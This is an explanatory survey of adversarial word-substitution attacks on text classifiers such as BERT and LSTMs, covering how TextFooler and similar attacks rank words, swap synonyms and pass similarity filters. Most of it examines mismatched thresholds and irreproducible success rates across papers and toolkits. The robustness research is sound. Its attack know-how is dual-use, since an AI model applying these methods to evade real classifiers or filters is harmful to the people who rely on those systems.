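# Inconsistent attack settings and reproducibility in research on adversarial text

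## How an attack on a text classifier works

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a text, such as positive or negative for a film review, spam or not spam for an email, or one of four topics for a news story. An adversarial attack takes a text that the classifier labels correctly and alters it slightly until the classifier mislabels it. Researchers run such attacks to measure how robust a classifier is, and they usually report the share of texts on which the attack works.

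Most of the published figures discussed here date from 2018 to 2023 and concern two kinds of classifier that were standard at the time, LSTMs and BERT. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a text word by word. BERT is a larger network that Google researchers pre-trained on general text in 2018 and that others fine-tune for particular tasks. Many of the reported rates are above 90 percent, but they are hard to compare because nearly every paper set up its attack differently.

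### Why text has no invisible change

The classifier under attack is called the victim model. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes an adversarial example as a text altered so that the victim model fails on it but handles the original correctly. The alteration can be tiny. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a review that begins "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". BERT labels the review negative, but changing "film" to "films" makes BERT label it positive.

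The idea came from image classification, where it is easy to define. An image is a list of pixel values, so an attacker can add a small change Δx to the list and keep the size of Δx below a limit ε. In one common version, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. If ε is small enough, the two images look the same to a person, so the correct label clearly has not changed.

This does not carry over to words. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, give two reasons: text consists of symbols, so a "small" change is hard to define, and there is no standard measure of the distance between two texts. For example, 0.01 cannot be added to the word "good". Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) write in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that in language "all changes are perceptible".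 A short edit can even change the right answer. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, imagine an attacker who changes "she" to "he" in a text that a model must classify by gender. The model's output changes, as it should, because the correct label has changed too.

Some attacks are an exception because a reader cannot see the changes. They exploit the way computers encode text, either by inserting characters that do not display on screen or by swapping a letter for a look-alike from another alphabet. An attacker who works with ordinary words needs some other rule for what counts as a small enough change, and different papers picked different rules. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) copies the formula used for images, including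 ε, but enforces it by requiring no misspellings, no grammatical errors and no significant shift in meaning.

### The four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, a paper that introduced a software library of the same name, split every attack into a goal function, a set of constraints, a transformation and a search method. The notation in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples* makes the first two precise. Let F be the victim model, x an input that F classifies correctly, and x_adv an altered version of x. The goal function G(F, x_adv) is true if the alteration has achieved what the attacker wanted. For an untargeted attack that means any wrong label; for a targeted attack, one particular wrong label. Each constraint C_i(x, x_adv) is true if the alteration passes a certain test. An attack on x succeeds if it finds an x_adv for which

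G(F, x_adv) is true, and C_i(x, x_adv) is true for every i from 1 to n.

The goal is defined in terms of the victim model F, while the constraints only compare one text with another. A researcher can therefore change the number of successful attacks by loosening or tightening the constraints, without changing the classifier.

Morris and colleagues sort constraints into four kinds, which they illustrate with altered versions of a line from Shakespeare. Few attacks enforce all four. The first kind requires the text to keep its meaning, which "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" does not. The second concerns grammar, and "Shall I compares thee" breaks it. The third limits how many characters may differ from the original. The fourth requires that a reader not suspect tampering, and "Am I gonna compare thee" would fail it.

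The transformation is the rule that proposes changes, such as "replace a word with one of its 50 nearest neighbours in an embedding space" (an embedding represents each word as a vector, so the distance between words can be measured). The search space is the set of all altered texts that the transformation can produce and the constraints allow. A 20-word review with 50 possible replacements for each word has 51^20 versions, or about 10^34, before any constraint applies.

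An attack therefore needs a fourth part, the search method, which determines which of these texts to try and in what order. It normally uses the victim model's scores as a guide. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit a text and receive a probability for each label. A white-box attacker also has the model's internal parameters and can compute directly which words matter most.

### TextFooler on one review

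*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that became a common baseline for later work. One of the film reviews attacked in the paper reads: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The victim model, an LSTM, labels it negative. The procedure and final text below come from the paper, but the scores and the order of the words are invented to illustrate the steps.

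TextFooler first ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word in turn, submits the remaining text, and records how far the score for the correct label falls. Say the full review scores 0.90 for negative and 0.10 for positive. Deleting "contrived" lowers the negative score to 0.60, so that word's importance is 0.30. If a deletion flips the label, the formula also adds the rise in the new label's score. A word whose removal lowers negative to 0.45 and raises positive to 0.55 would have an importance of 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 and rank near the top. The review has twelve words, so the ranking takes twelve queries, plus one for the original. TextFooler then discards stop words such as "the".

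Suppose "contrived" ranks first. TextFooler retrieves up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours in a set of counter-fitted embeddings, which are word vectors adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. The adjustment matters because in some ordinary embeddings, as Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) point out in *TextBugger*, "better" can be the nearest neighbour of "worst", since the two words occur in similar contexts.

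TextFooler then removes candidates that have a different part of speech from the word they would replace. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the result with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a model that turns a whole text into a vector. The angle between two vectors can be used to measure how similar the texts are. TextFooler drops any candidate whose similarity score is below a preset minimum.

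Jin and colleagues compare the new sentence with the original review in their prose, but with the current, partly altered version in their pseudocode. The two comparisons are the same for the first replacement. By the third, the pseudocode's rule is looser in that each version has to resemble only the one before it, so the text can drift from the original.

TextFooler queries the LSTM once more for each remaining candidate. If any candidates flip the label, it picks the one of those most similar to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the score for "negative" the most and moves on to the next word in the ranking. In this example, the attack changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the LSTM labelled the review positive. The attack would have failed if TextFooler had reached the end of the word list before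 the label changed.

When the search fails in this way, the search space may still contain an adversarial example. The search is greedy, so it never undoes an earlier replacement, and a different choice for the first word might have worked. The measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of inputs for which some permitted change would flip the classifier's prediction.

A successful attack does not always preserve the meaning of the text. The substitution "engineered circumstances" is a fair paraphrase, but in *BAE*, Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) ran TextFooler on "This film offers many delights and surprises" and got "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". That sentence counts as a success because it passed the automatic filters and flipped BERT's prediction. It is hard to call it a valid adversarial example, which must flip the prediction and also keep the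 original meaning in the judgment of human readers.

### The other attacks that recur

Seven more attacks appear repeatedly in this literature. They all rely on the victim model's scores and differ mainly in where they get replacements and how they search.

- The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues keeps a population of altered copies of the text and, in each round, makes new copies by mixing the words of two high-scoring ones and then swapping one further word.
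- PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), from Ren and colleagues, takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. It replaces words in an order that depends both on how much the original word matters and on how much damage its best synonym does.
- BERT-Attack gets its replacements from BERT itself. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, run the pre-trained version, which can predict likely words for any position in a sentence, against a victim model fine-tuned from it.
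- BAE, by Garg and Ramakrishnan, also uses BERT's predictions, but hides the target word before asking for them, and can insert a new word beside the old one as well as replace it.
- PSO (particle swarm optimization), from Zang and colleagues, draws substitutes from HowNet, a database that breaks words into basic units of meaning, and moves a "swarm" of candidate texts towards the best ones found so far.
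- TextBugger, from Li, Ji and colleagues, tries five small "bugs" on each important word, four of them misspellings or look-alike characters and one a neighbouring word, and keeps whichever hurts the correct label most. It has a white-box version too.
- DeepWordBug, from Gao and colleagues, only misspells. A word like "herat" is missing from the classifier's dictionary, so the classifier treats it as unknown.

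### What the numbers measure

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs whose prediction the attack flips with a permitted change. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test inputs that the victim model still classifies correctly after the attack. The two are easy to confuse because both are percentages and one rises as the other falls.

TextFooler's attack on BERT shows how accuracy under attack relates to success rate. Jin and colleagues tested 1,000 short film reviews. BERT's accuracy was 86.0 percent before the attack and 11.5 percent under attack. The attack therefore flipped 745 of the 860 reviews that BERT had classified correctly, a success rate of 86.6 percent. Dividing by all 1,000 reviews instead would give 74.5 percent, so a paper has to state which denominator it uses.

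Researchers also measure a successful attack's modification rate and query count. The modification rate is the percentage of an input's words that the attack changed. It was 25 percent (three of twelve words) in the review about contrived situations and averaged 16.7 percent in the BERT experiment. The query count is the number of times the attack called the victim model for one input, which averaged 166 in that experiment. Some researchers also set a query budget, a maximum number of calls after which the attack counts as failed. Anyone attacking a commercial service faces such a limit in practice, because these services restrict free use.

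### Comparing two success rates

A success rate depends on the victim model and the full set of attack settings, so two rates can be compared only if the other settings match, and they often don't. On IMDB, a collection of longer film reviews, Jin and colleagues reported success rates of 99.7 percent for TextFooler and 97.0 percent for the genetic attack, which looks like a small advantage for TextFooler.

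The 97.0 is identical to the figure that Alzantot and colleagues had published a year earlier, and a good deal differs between the experiments the two papers describe:

| | Genetic attack (2018) | TextFooler (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Victim model | LSTM with 128 units | Bidirectional LSTM with 150 units |
| Review length | Limited to 100 words | 215 words on average |
| Replacements considered per word | 8 nearest neighbours | Up to 50 nearest neighbours |
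| Main filter on context | Language model keeps the 4 likeliest | Part of speech and USE similarity |
| Cap on words changed | 20 percent | None in the algorithm |
| Search | Genetic, at most 20 rounds | Greedy, by word importance |

Jin and colleagues say the comparison uses the same target model, and both targets are LSTMs trained on IMDB reviews. But a difference in any row of the table could explain the 2.7-point gap, or conceal a larger gap in either direction. Discussing the same two attacks, Morris and colleagues object that when a new attack changes both the search and the constraints, a higher success rate may reflect a better search or merely more lenient constraints.

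The TextAttack library offers each published attack as a recipe, a ready-made version with all its settings fixed. Anyone can run two recipes on the same victim model and the same reviews, but each recipe still has its own constraints and thresholds, so TextAttack's developers advise against comparing them directly.

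## Finding the settings behind a published result

A researcher who wants to repeat a published attack can look for its settings in the paper, the code released with it, and a toolkit's recipe. These settings often differ, so the researcher has to work out which values produced the published number. The values then have to be converted to a common unit, because the same limit can appear as 0.5 in one place and 0.88 in another.

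### TextFooler's two thresholds

Besides its USE filter on texts, TextFooler has a filter on words, which compares a candidate's vector with that of the word it would replace. Jin and colleagues describe both filters in terms of cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Their paper sets the minimum for words at 0.7, but for texts it mentions only a "preset threshold" without giving its value.

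TextAttack's developers checked the released code for the actual values and recorded them in the comments of their recipe. They write that the word threshold is 0.5, not 0.7. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of up to 46 degrees between two word vectors, and 0.5 allows up to 60, so the code accepts more distant "synonyms" than the paper suggests.

In the text filter they found a mistake. The code uses angular similarity, which is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two text vectors in radians. Dividing by π puts the score on a scale from 0 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction). TextFooler's code leaves out the division. It computes 1 − θ and requires the result to be at least 0.5, which means:

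θ ≤ 0.5 radians, or 28.6 degrees.

To apply the same limit with the correct formula, the threshold has to change:

angular similarity ≥ 1 − 0.5/π = 0.841

cosine similarity ≥ cos(0.5) = 0.878

So thresholds of 0.5, 0.841 and 0.878 are all the same test. A reader who took the 0.5 in the code for a cosine would allow an angle of 60 degrees, and one who corrected the formula but kept the 0.5 would allow 90 degrees, which filters out very little. The missing π therefore made TextFooler's text filter much stricter than a reader would expect from the 0.5, while its word filter was looser than the paper states.

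The paper and the code also differ in how they rank words. A user on GitHub, which hosts the code, pointed out that the paper deletes each word, while the code replaces it with a placeholder for unknown words. A reply in the thread reports that in a test of both methods "the difference is not obvious". TextAttack's recipe deletes the word, so it follows the paper on ranking even though it follows the code on thresholds. The recipe also lets nouns and verbs replace each other. Jin and colleagues do not mention this exception to the part-of-speech filter.

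### The 15-word window

Jin and colleagues describe the text filter as comparing whole sentences, but the recipe compares only a 15-word window around the changed word, before and after the replacement. The difference matters most for long texts. Replacing one word in an average IMDB review of 215 words will barely move the vector for the whole review, but it can substantially move the vector for a 15-word extract.

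TextAttack's code gives texts shorter than the window a similarity score of 1, so they pass the test whatever the replacement is. The review about "contrived situations" has twelve words, so the text filter would not apply to it under this recipe.

BAE has nearly the same exemption. TextAttack's BAE recipe quotes an email in which one of BAE's authors explains that BAE kept most of TextFooler's specifications, including the window. For inputs shorter than the window, BAE lowered the threshold to 0.1, which the author says amounts to "almost always accepting the new text".

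The exemption probably explains an odd result in the TextFooler paper. One of its data sets is SNLI, in which a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. Jin and colleagues report that the altered SNLI texts that fooled BERT had an average similarity of 0.45 to the originals, which is below the minimum on any reading of the threshold. Drift over successive replacements could explain some of the shortfall, but there was little room for it, because the SNLI texts averaged 8 words and the attack changed 18.5 percent of their words, or about one and a half per text. Removing the filter also made hardly any difference on SNLI. BERT's accuracy under attack fell from 4.0 to 3.6 percent, compared with a fall from 11.5 to 6.2 percent on short film reviews. Both results are what one would expect if the filter rarely applied to SNLI.

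The same check works on BAE. Garg and Ramakrishnan state a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8, yet when BAE only replaced words, its successful attacks on BERT averaged 0.772 on Amazon reviews and 0.764 on MPQA, a collection of opinion texts. If every text had met the minimum, both averages would be at least 0.8, so a reader can tell from the paper alone that the filter did not work as described.

### Settings of five recipes

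The genetic attack limits word distance in a different unit. Morris and colleagues print its setting as a maximum squared distance of 0.5 between two word vectors. For vectors u and v of length 1, the squared distance is

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2 − 2cos θ.

Setting this equal to 0.5 gives cos θ = 0.75. The genetic attack is therefore stricter about individual words than TextFooler, even if TextFooler uses the 0.7 given in its paper.

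The table gives the settings in TextAttack's recipes, with the conversions. All five recipes also leave stop words unchanged and change each word at most once.

| Recipe | Candidates per word | Word-level filter | Text-level filter | Order of replacement | Most words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | Cosine ≥ 0.5; part of speech | USE angular ≥ 0.841 (cosine 0.878); 15-word window; compared with previous version | Importance, by deleting the word | No limit |
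| Genetic attack | 8 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | Squared distance ≤ 0.5 (cosine ≥ 0.75) | Language model keeps the 4 likeliest | No ranking; population of 60, at most 20 rounds | 20% |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms, no set number | None | None | Importance combined with the effect of the best synonym | No limit |
| BERT-Attack | 48 predictions from BERT | None | USE cosine ≥ 0.2; whole text; compared with original | Importance, by replacing the word with a placeholder | 40% |
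| BAE (replacement only) | 50 predictions from BERT | Part of speech | USE cosine ≥ 0.936; 15-word window; compared with original | Importance, by deleting the word | No limit |

Similarity thresholds vary widely. PWWS has none, and BERT-Attack's cosine threshold of 0.2 allows an angle of up to 78 degrees. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran four of these recipes on news stories. BERT-Attack succeeded 79 percent of the time and BAE 14 percent, although both take their replacements from BERT. The most likely reason is BAE's much stricter USE threshold.

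A constraint on this list may also not have been applied to every text in the original experiments. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) point out in *Searching for a Search Method* that the original code for the genetic attack and PSO mixes two altered texts without checking the result against the constraints. They added the check to their own versions. Some of the successes in the original papers could therefore be texts that the stated constraints forbid.

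### Settings that came by email

Part of BERT-Attack's row in the table comes from correspondence. Li and colleagues mention a threshold for USE similarity when describing BERT-Attack's metrics, but do not give its value. One of them told TextAttack's developers that the threshold depended on the data set: between 0.4 and 0.7 for data sets like IMDB, and between 0 and 0.2 for those like MNLI, which resembles SNLI. Li and colleagues applied the threshold after the attack had finished, to discard successful texts with low scores.

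The recipe instead uses a threshold of 0.2 everywhere and applies it during the search. Both choices can raise the success rate on IMDB. A threshold of 0.2 accepts more texts than one of 0.4 or more, and filtering during the search lets the attack try another word when a candidate fails, whereas filtering at the end can only turn a success into a failure.

TextAttack's recipe also lacks the antonym filter that the paper describes. BERT's predictions for a position often include antonyms, so Li and colleagues used a synonym dictionary to remove them for sentiment tasks. Without that filter, and with a USE threshold of 0.2, little prevents the attack from changing "good" to "bad" and counting the new prediction as a success.

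Users may well change the recipe's settings too. Its documentation warns that the attack is "super slow" and suggests using fewer candidates, so a paper that reports running BERT-Attack with TextAttack may not have used 48.

### Two doubtful labels

TextAttack's recipe for BAE uses a threshold of 0.936338, but the BAE paper gives 0.8. TextAttack's developers reasoned that BAE's code, which builds on TextFooler's, would have inherited the missing π. In that case, its real test was 1 − θ ≥ 0.8, or θ ≤ 0.2 radians. The equivalent threshold for the correct angular similarity is 1 − 0.2/π = 0.936338, which matches the recipe.

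But the recipe passes that number along with the instruction to use cosine similarity. The label could have been a harmless slip if the software had computed an angular similarity anyway, but it does not. TextAttack's source code has a separate function for each, and "cosine" selects the plain cosine. The recipe therefore applies an angular threshold to a cosine score. The effect on the largest permitted angle is considerable:

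- The paper's cosine of 0.8 allows 37 degrees.
- BAE's own code, if it did lack the division by π, allows 11 degrees.
- The recipe's cosine of 0.936 allows 21 degrees.

A cosine threshold that matched BAE's code would be cos(0.2) = 0.980. Hauser and colleagues list BAE's threshold as a cosine of 0.936. That is correct for the recipe they ran, but it doesn't match the BAE paper or, on this reasoning, the original code.

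The other doubtful label is in a benchmark of defenses, *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021). It describes USE similarity as a cosine and sets the minimum to 0.84, citing the TextFooler and TextAttack papers. But 0.84 is TextFooler's threshold for angular similarity, which is equivalent to a cosine of 0.878. If the benchmark did use a cosine of 0.84, it allowed an angle of up to 33 degrees between sentence embeddings, instead of 28.6.

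The mistake may be only in the paper's wording. The benchmark runs on TextAttack, whose USE constraint computes angular similarity unless the user chooses another metric. If the benchmark used that default, its attacks had the intended limit. Someone who rebuilt the benchmark from the paper's description would still get a looser limit.

### Other toolkits and other versions

OpenAttack, another library of text attacks, offers many of the same methods under the same names. Its version of BERT-Attack uses 36 candidates per word and stops after changing about 20 percent of the words, while TextAttack's version uses 48 candidates and has a limit of 40 percent. OpenAttack's version also has no USE threshold. Its code includes an optional antonym filter, which is off by default. The loop that ranks the words ends one word early, so the attack never replaces the last word of a text.

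OpenAttack's version of BAE copies the 0.936 similarity threshold from TextAttack, along with the comment that derives it. However, it compares whole texts instead of 15-word windows, adds a cap of about 20 percent on the words changed, and measures each word's importance by inserting a placeholder after it instead of deleting it.

The defaults in OpenAttack's *Attackers API* differ for other attacks as well. The genetic attack uses a population of 20, compared with 60 in TextAttack. DeepWordBug may alter at most five words, whereas TextAttack limits it to 30 single-character edits. TextFooler keeps the original code's window of 15 and threshold of 0.5, so a user has to check that the similarity formula used with that threshold also lacks the division by π. A researcher who reports only "we ran BERT-Attack" or "we ran BAE" leaves out much of what determines the result.

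TextAttack's recipes have been fairly stable. The online documentation gives the same settings for TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE as Morris and colleagues printed in 2020, though the number of attacks has grown from 16 to 24. But a recipe also depends on other software. TextAttack loads version 3 of the standard USE model by default and version 5 of a larger model on request. Different encoders can give the same two sentences different scores, so a threshold of 0.841 is the same test only when the encoder is the same. Jin and colleagues do not say which version of the encoder they used.

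One line is enough to record which release a paper used. For example, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples* tested the attacks with TextAttack v0.2.10, according to a note accompanying its code, as indexed by the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms.

### Published and rerun success rates

Morris and colleagues tested their recipes by running them on classifiers that come with TextAttack and comparing the results with the published figures. They attacked 1,000 texts from each data set except IMDB, where they used 100 because some attacks would have taken more than four days on 1,000.

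The comparison covers 18 published success rates. The rerun came within 3 points of nine of them, including five for TextFooler, and differed from the other nine by 4 to 24 points. In the table, MR contains short film reviews, and AG News contains news stories on four topics.

| Attack | Victim model and data | Published (%) | Rerun (%) | Reason that Morris and colleagues give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
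| Genetic attack | LSTM, IMDB | 97.0 | 73.0 | Stricter language-model filter |
| BAE | LSTM, IMDB | 73.2 | 88.8 | Victim model trained with different word embeddings |
| BAE | LSTM, MR | 70.2 | 74.4 | Victim model trained with different word embeddings |
| BAE | BERT, MR | 48.3 | 61.5 | None |
| BAE | BERT, IMDB | 45.9 | 55.6 | None |
| TextFooler | BERT, IMDB | 85.0 | 100.0 | None |
| TextFooler | BERT, AG News | 86.7 | 79.5 | None |
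| PSO | BERT, SNLI | 78.9 | 91.8 | More synonyms to choose from |
| DeepWordBug | LSTM, AG News | 72.5 | 83.4 | None |

The largest gap is between two different versions of the genetic attack. Morris and colleagues used a faster variant from later work, with a different language model. This variant uses up to five words of context and compares each replacement with the original word instead of the previous replacement. They expected these tighter rules to lower the success rate. The victim model was also different, so the 24-point gap cannot be attributed entirely to the filter.

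The explanation for BAE is weaker. According to Morris and colleagues, the LSTMs in the BAE paper used counter-fitted embeddings and TextAttack's LSTMs used ordinary ones, which makes TextAttack's easier to fool with synonyms from the counter-fitted set. But BAE takes its replacements from BERT, not from that set. And the explanation cannot apply to the BERT classifiers, where the success rate on MR rose from 48.3 to 61.5 percent. (The published figure is itself a calculation: Garg and Ramakrishnan report that accuracy fell from 85.28 to 44.05 percent, and the drop of 41.23 points is 48.3 percent of 85.28.)

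The mislabelled threshold could account for part of the rise on BERT. If BAE's code allowed 11 degrees and the recipe allows 21, the recipe has more texts to choose from and should succeed more often. But the recipe is stricter in another way, because it compares each new text with the original, while BAE's code compared it with the previous version. Separating the two effects would require runs that change one setting at a time.

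For PSO, the rerun merged three synonym sets that the original study had kept separate, one for each data set. Morris and colleagues say this makes their version "slightly more successful". That explanation fits the gaps of under 3 points in the four other PSO comparisons better than the 13-point gap on SNLI.

The two TextFooler gaps are unexplained and point in opposite directions. The IMDB rerun used only 100 reviews, but even a sample that small would almost never give a 100 percent success rate if the true rate were 85 percent. For AG News, Hauser and colleagues fine-tuned their own BERT, attacked 1,000 news stories with TextAttack's TextFooler recipe and got a success rate of 85.0 percent, which is 5.5 points above the 79.5 percent from TextAttack's developers and close to the published 86.7 percent. Both runs used the same recipe on the same kind of model, so the difference suggests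 that the fine-tuning of the victim model matters, as does the choice of test texts to some extent.

A rerun can match a published success rate and still differ in other respects. On SNLI, TextFooler's success rate against BERT is 95.5 percent as published and 96.3 percent in the rerun, but its modification rate falls from 18.5 to 7.2 percent. PSO's modification rate on SNLI also falls by nearly half. These drops would follow if TextAttack divided the number of changed words by the length of both sentences in a pair, while the published rates used the length of the attacked sentence alone.

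### A failed replication

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues published an attack that uses Metropolis-Hastings sampling, which proposes random changes and keeps or rejects each one with a probability that depends on the result. They reported that it outperformed the genetic attack. Yoo and colleagues object that the comparison was uneven because only the genetic attack had a constraint to preserve the meaning of the text.

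They also left the attack out of their own benchmark "due to failure to replicate its results". They give this reason in a footnote that does not explain what they tried or how far short their numbers fell. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the attack is weaker than Zhang and colleagues reported or the replication lacked a setting used in the original experiment.

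## Choosing similarity and grammar thresholds

A similarity threshold stands in for a human judgment that the altered text means the same as the original. Jin and colleagues say TextFooler preserves both meaning and grammar. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*, Morris and colleagues tested this claim by having people rate the output of TextFooler and the genetic attack. They used the ratings to choose stricter thresholds, which cut TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 85–95 percent to 5–15 percent.

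### How people rated the altered texts

Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, MR (short film reviews) and Yelp (business reviews), and the genetic attack against an LSTM on IMDB. For each attack and data set, they picked 100 successful outputs at random and collected ten ratings of each from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

The workers saw the original and the altered text side by side, with the differences highlighted. They rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the minimum for a valid change. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

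The wording of the question matters. Mechanical Turk's ready-made form asks how similar two texts are, but Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call texts similar when the texts share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. Workers often disagreed even with the clearer question. On average, only about five of the ten gave the most common answer, so the rating of any single text is rough.

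Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler scored higher because of its USE filter, which the genetic attack lacks. They did not test this, and the two attacks also had different victim models. But a stricter limit on individual words evidently does not guarantee better ratings. The genetic attack requires a cosine of at least 0.75, against 0.5 for TextFooler, and its texts averaged 2.70 on IMDB, compared with 3.41 for TextFooler's.

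LanguageTool, a free grammar checker that works mainly from hand-written rules, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50 percent of TextFooler's outputs and 32 percent of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people hardly ever make. Across 3,115 pairs of texts, LanguageTool flagged "a" or "an" before a plural 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions. One review that began "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick".

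The last test was whether readers would notice the changes. Workers saw a mix of original and TextFooler-altered MR reviews, one at a time, and guessed whether each was real or computer-altered. Overall, they were right 69.2 percent of the time (1,384 of 2,000 guesses), where random guessing would give 50 percent. They caught 57 percent of the altered reviews (570 of 1,000) and wrongly flagged 18.6 percent of the originals (186 of 1,000).

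### From ratings to thresholds

To find a similarity threshold for words, Morris and colleagues asked workers, for pairs of words, whether replacing the first with the second would generally preserve the meaning of a sentence. They grouped the pairs by cosine similarity in the counter-fitted embeddings, in steps of 0.02, looked at the average answer for each group, and chose 0.9. They do not report in the paper how many pairs or workers they used.

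They then kept the word threshold at 0.9 and generated altered texts at five sentence thresholds: 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Ten workers rated each of 100 texts per threshold, for a total of 5,000 ratings. At 0.98, the workers agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same. Because every text had passed the word threshold of 0.9, the study does not show whether 0.98 would be enough with a lower word threshold.

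The third addition was LanguageTool, which rejects any replacement that introduces an error it can detect. Morris and colleagues call the resulting attack TFAdjusted, which searches the same way as TextFooler and differs only in its constraints.

According to their paper's appendix, Morris and colleagues chose the 0.98 threshold using a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge sentence similarity, whereas TextFooler uses USE. Because the encoders differ, the change from TextFooler's cosine threshold of 0.878 to 0.98 does not measure how much stricter the filter became.

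Other descriptions of the attack do not mention the change. Morris and colleagues call 0.98 a USE threshold in the notes that accompany their code. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) lists the settings of eight attacks and also gives USE as TFAdjusted's encoder. Anyone who rebuilds TFAdjusted from either description will get a different attack from the one in the appendix.

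### TextFooler before and after

The table compares TextFooler and TFAdjusted attacks on BERT. Morris and colleagues did not collect ratings for SNLI or MNLI, the two data sets of sentence pairs.

| Data set | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler (%) | Success rate, TFAdjusted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
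| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1 | 14.8 |

The average ratings rose to about 4, though the Yelp average was just below the proposed minimum. Even with an average of 4.06, people could still reject many of the individual texts. Workers also found the new texts harder to spot, and their accuracy on MR fell from 69.2 to 58.8 percent.

In the appendix, Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen MR reviews with the result of each attack. TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. In "always watchable yet hardly memorable", TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", which turns a criticism into something closer to praise. TFAdjusted found no permitted change for that review. It succeeded only on a review that mentions a film's "clever bits", which it changed to "clever traits" and TextFooler changed to "clever smithereens".

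The TextFooler column may not come entirely from new runs, because its figures for IMDB and MR exactly match those that can be calculated from Jin and colleagues' paper. When Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler's search and constraints on 1,000 MR reviews for another experiment, the success rate was 91.1 percent. Using that rate, the fall on MR would be 80.5 points instead of 76.0, which does not change the conclusion.

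The same contrast appears on a larger sample. From 9,595 training reviews in MR, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples (77 percent) and TFAdjusted produced 825 (9 percent). Morris and colleagues added each set to the training data and fine-tuned BERT five times with different random seeds. TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews, while TFAdjusted's raised it slightly. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack.

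TextAttack's documentation page *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples* recommends thresholds derived from human evaluation, but the library's standard TextFooler recipe keeps the original limits. The TFAdjusted recipe is in the paper's code, so researchers have to seek it out.

### Which constraint did the work

Morris and colleagues removed the constraints from TFAdjusted one at a time to see how much each contributed. The table gives the resulting success rates in percent.

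| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.3 |
| Word similarity | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 69.8 | 82.7 |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 44.4 |
| Grammar check | 15.0 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 15.4 |

(The rate for MNLI with all constraints is 14.3 here and 14.8 in the main results. Morris and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

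The word limit reduces the attack's success most on every data set. Without it, the attack succeeds on 87.1 percent of IMDB reviews, even with the sentence threshold of 0.98 and the grammar check still in place. This is slightly above the 85.0 percent given for TextFooler itself. A high sentence threshold alone therefore offers little protection, at least on long reviews, where the attack has many words to try.

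This experiment measures only how much each constraint lowers the success rate. Morris and colleagues did not collect new ratings for the three weakened attacks, so they cannot say which constraint best preserves meaning. A constraint could lower the success rate sharply by rejecting good changes along with bad ones.

### Changes that the filters miss

Chiang and Lee tested whether a word threshold can tell good replacements from bad ones. They judged the replacements using WordNet, which lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. In a film review that says "I highly recommend it", "commend" matches the sense of "recommend", while "urge" is a synonym for a different sense.

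They took words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News stories and measured how well a cosine threshold separated synonyms of the right sense from other kinds of replacement. The score they used, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing:

- 0.980 for antonyms
- 0.900 for random common words and 0.919 for random rare ones
- 0.627 for synonyms of the wrong sense
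- 0.433 for other forms of the same word, such as a different tense

A word threshold can remove antonyms and unrelated words, but it does poorly with synonyms of the wrong sense. The last score is below 0.5 because other forms of a word tend to lie closer to it than its true synonyms do. Raising the threshold removes true synonyms before it removes changes of tense or number.

Chiang and Lee saw this in the output of TFAdjusted, which often changes only the form of a verb. They consider most of these changes ungrammatical, but some are harmless. TFAdjusted made the change from "film" to "films" that flipped BERT's prediction on a review.

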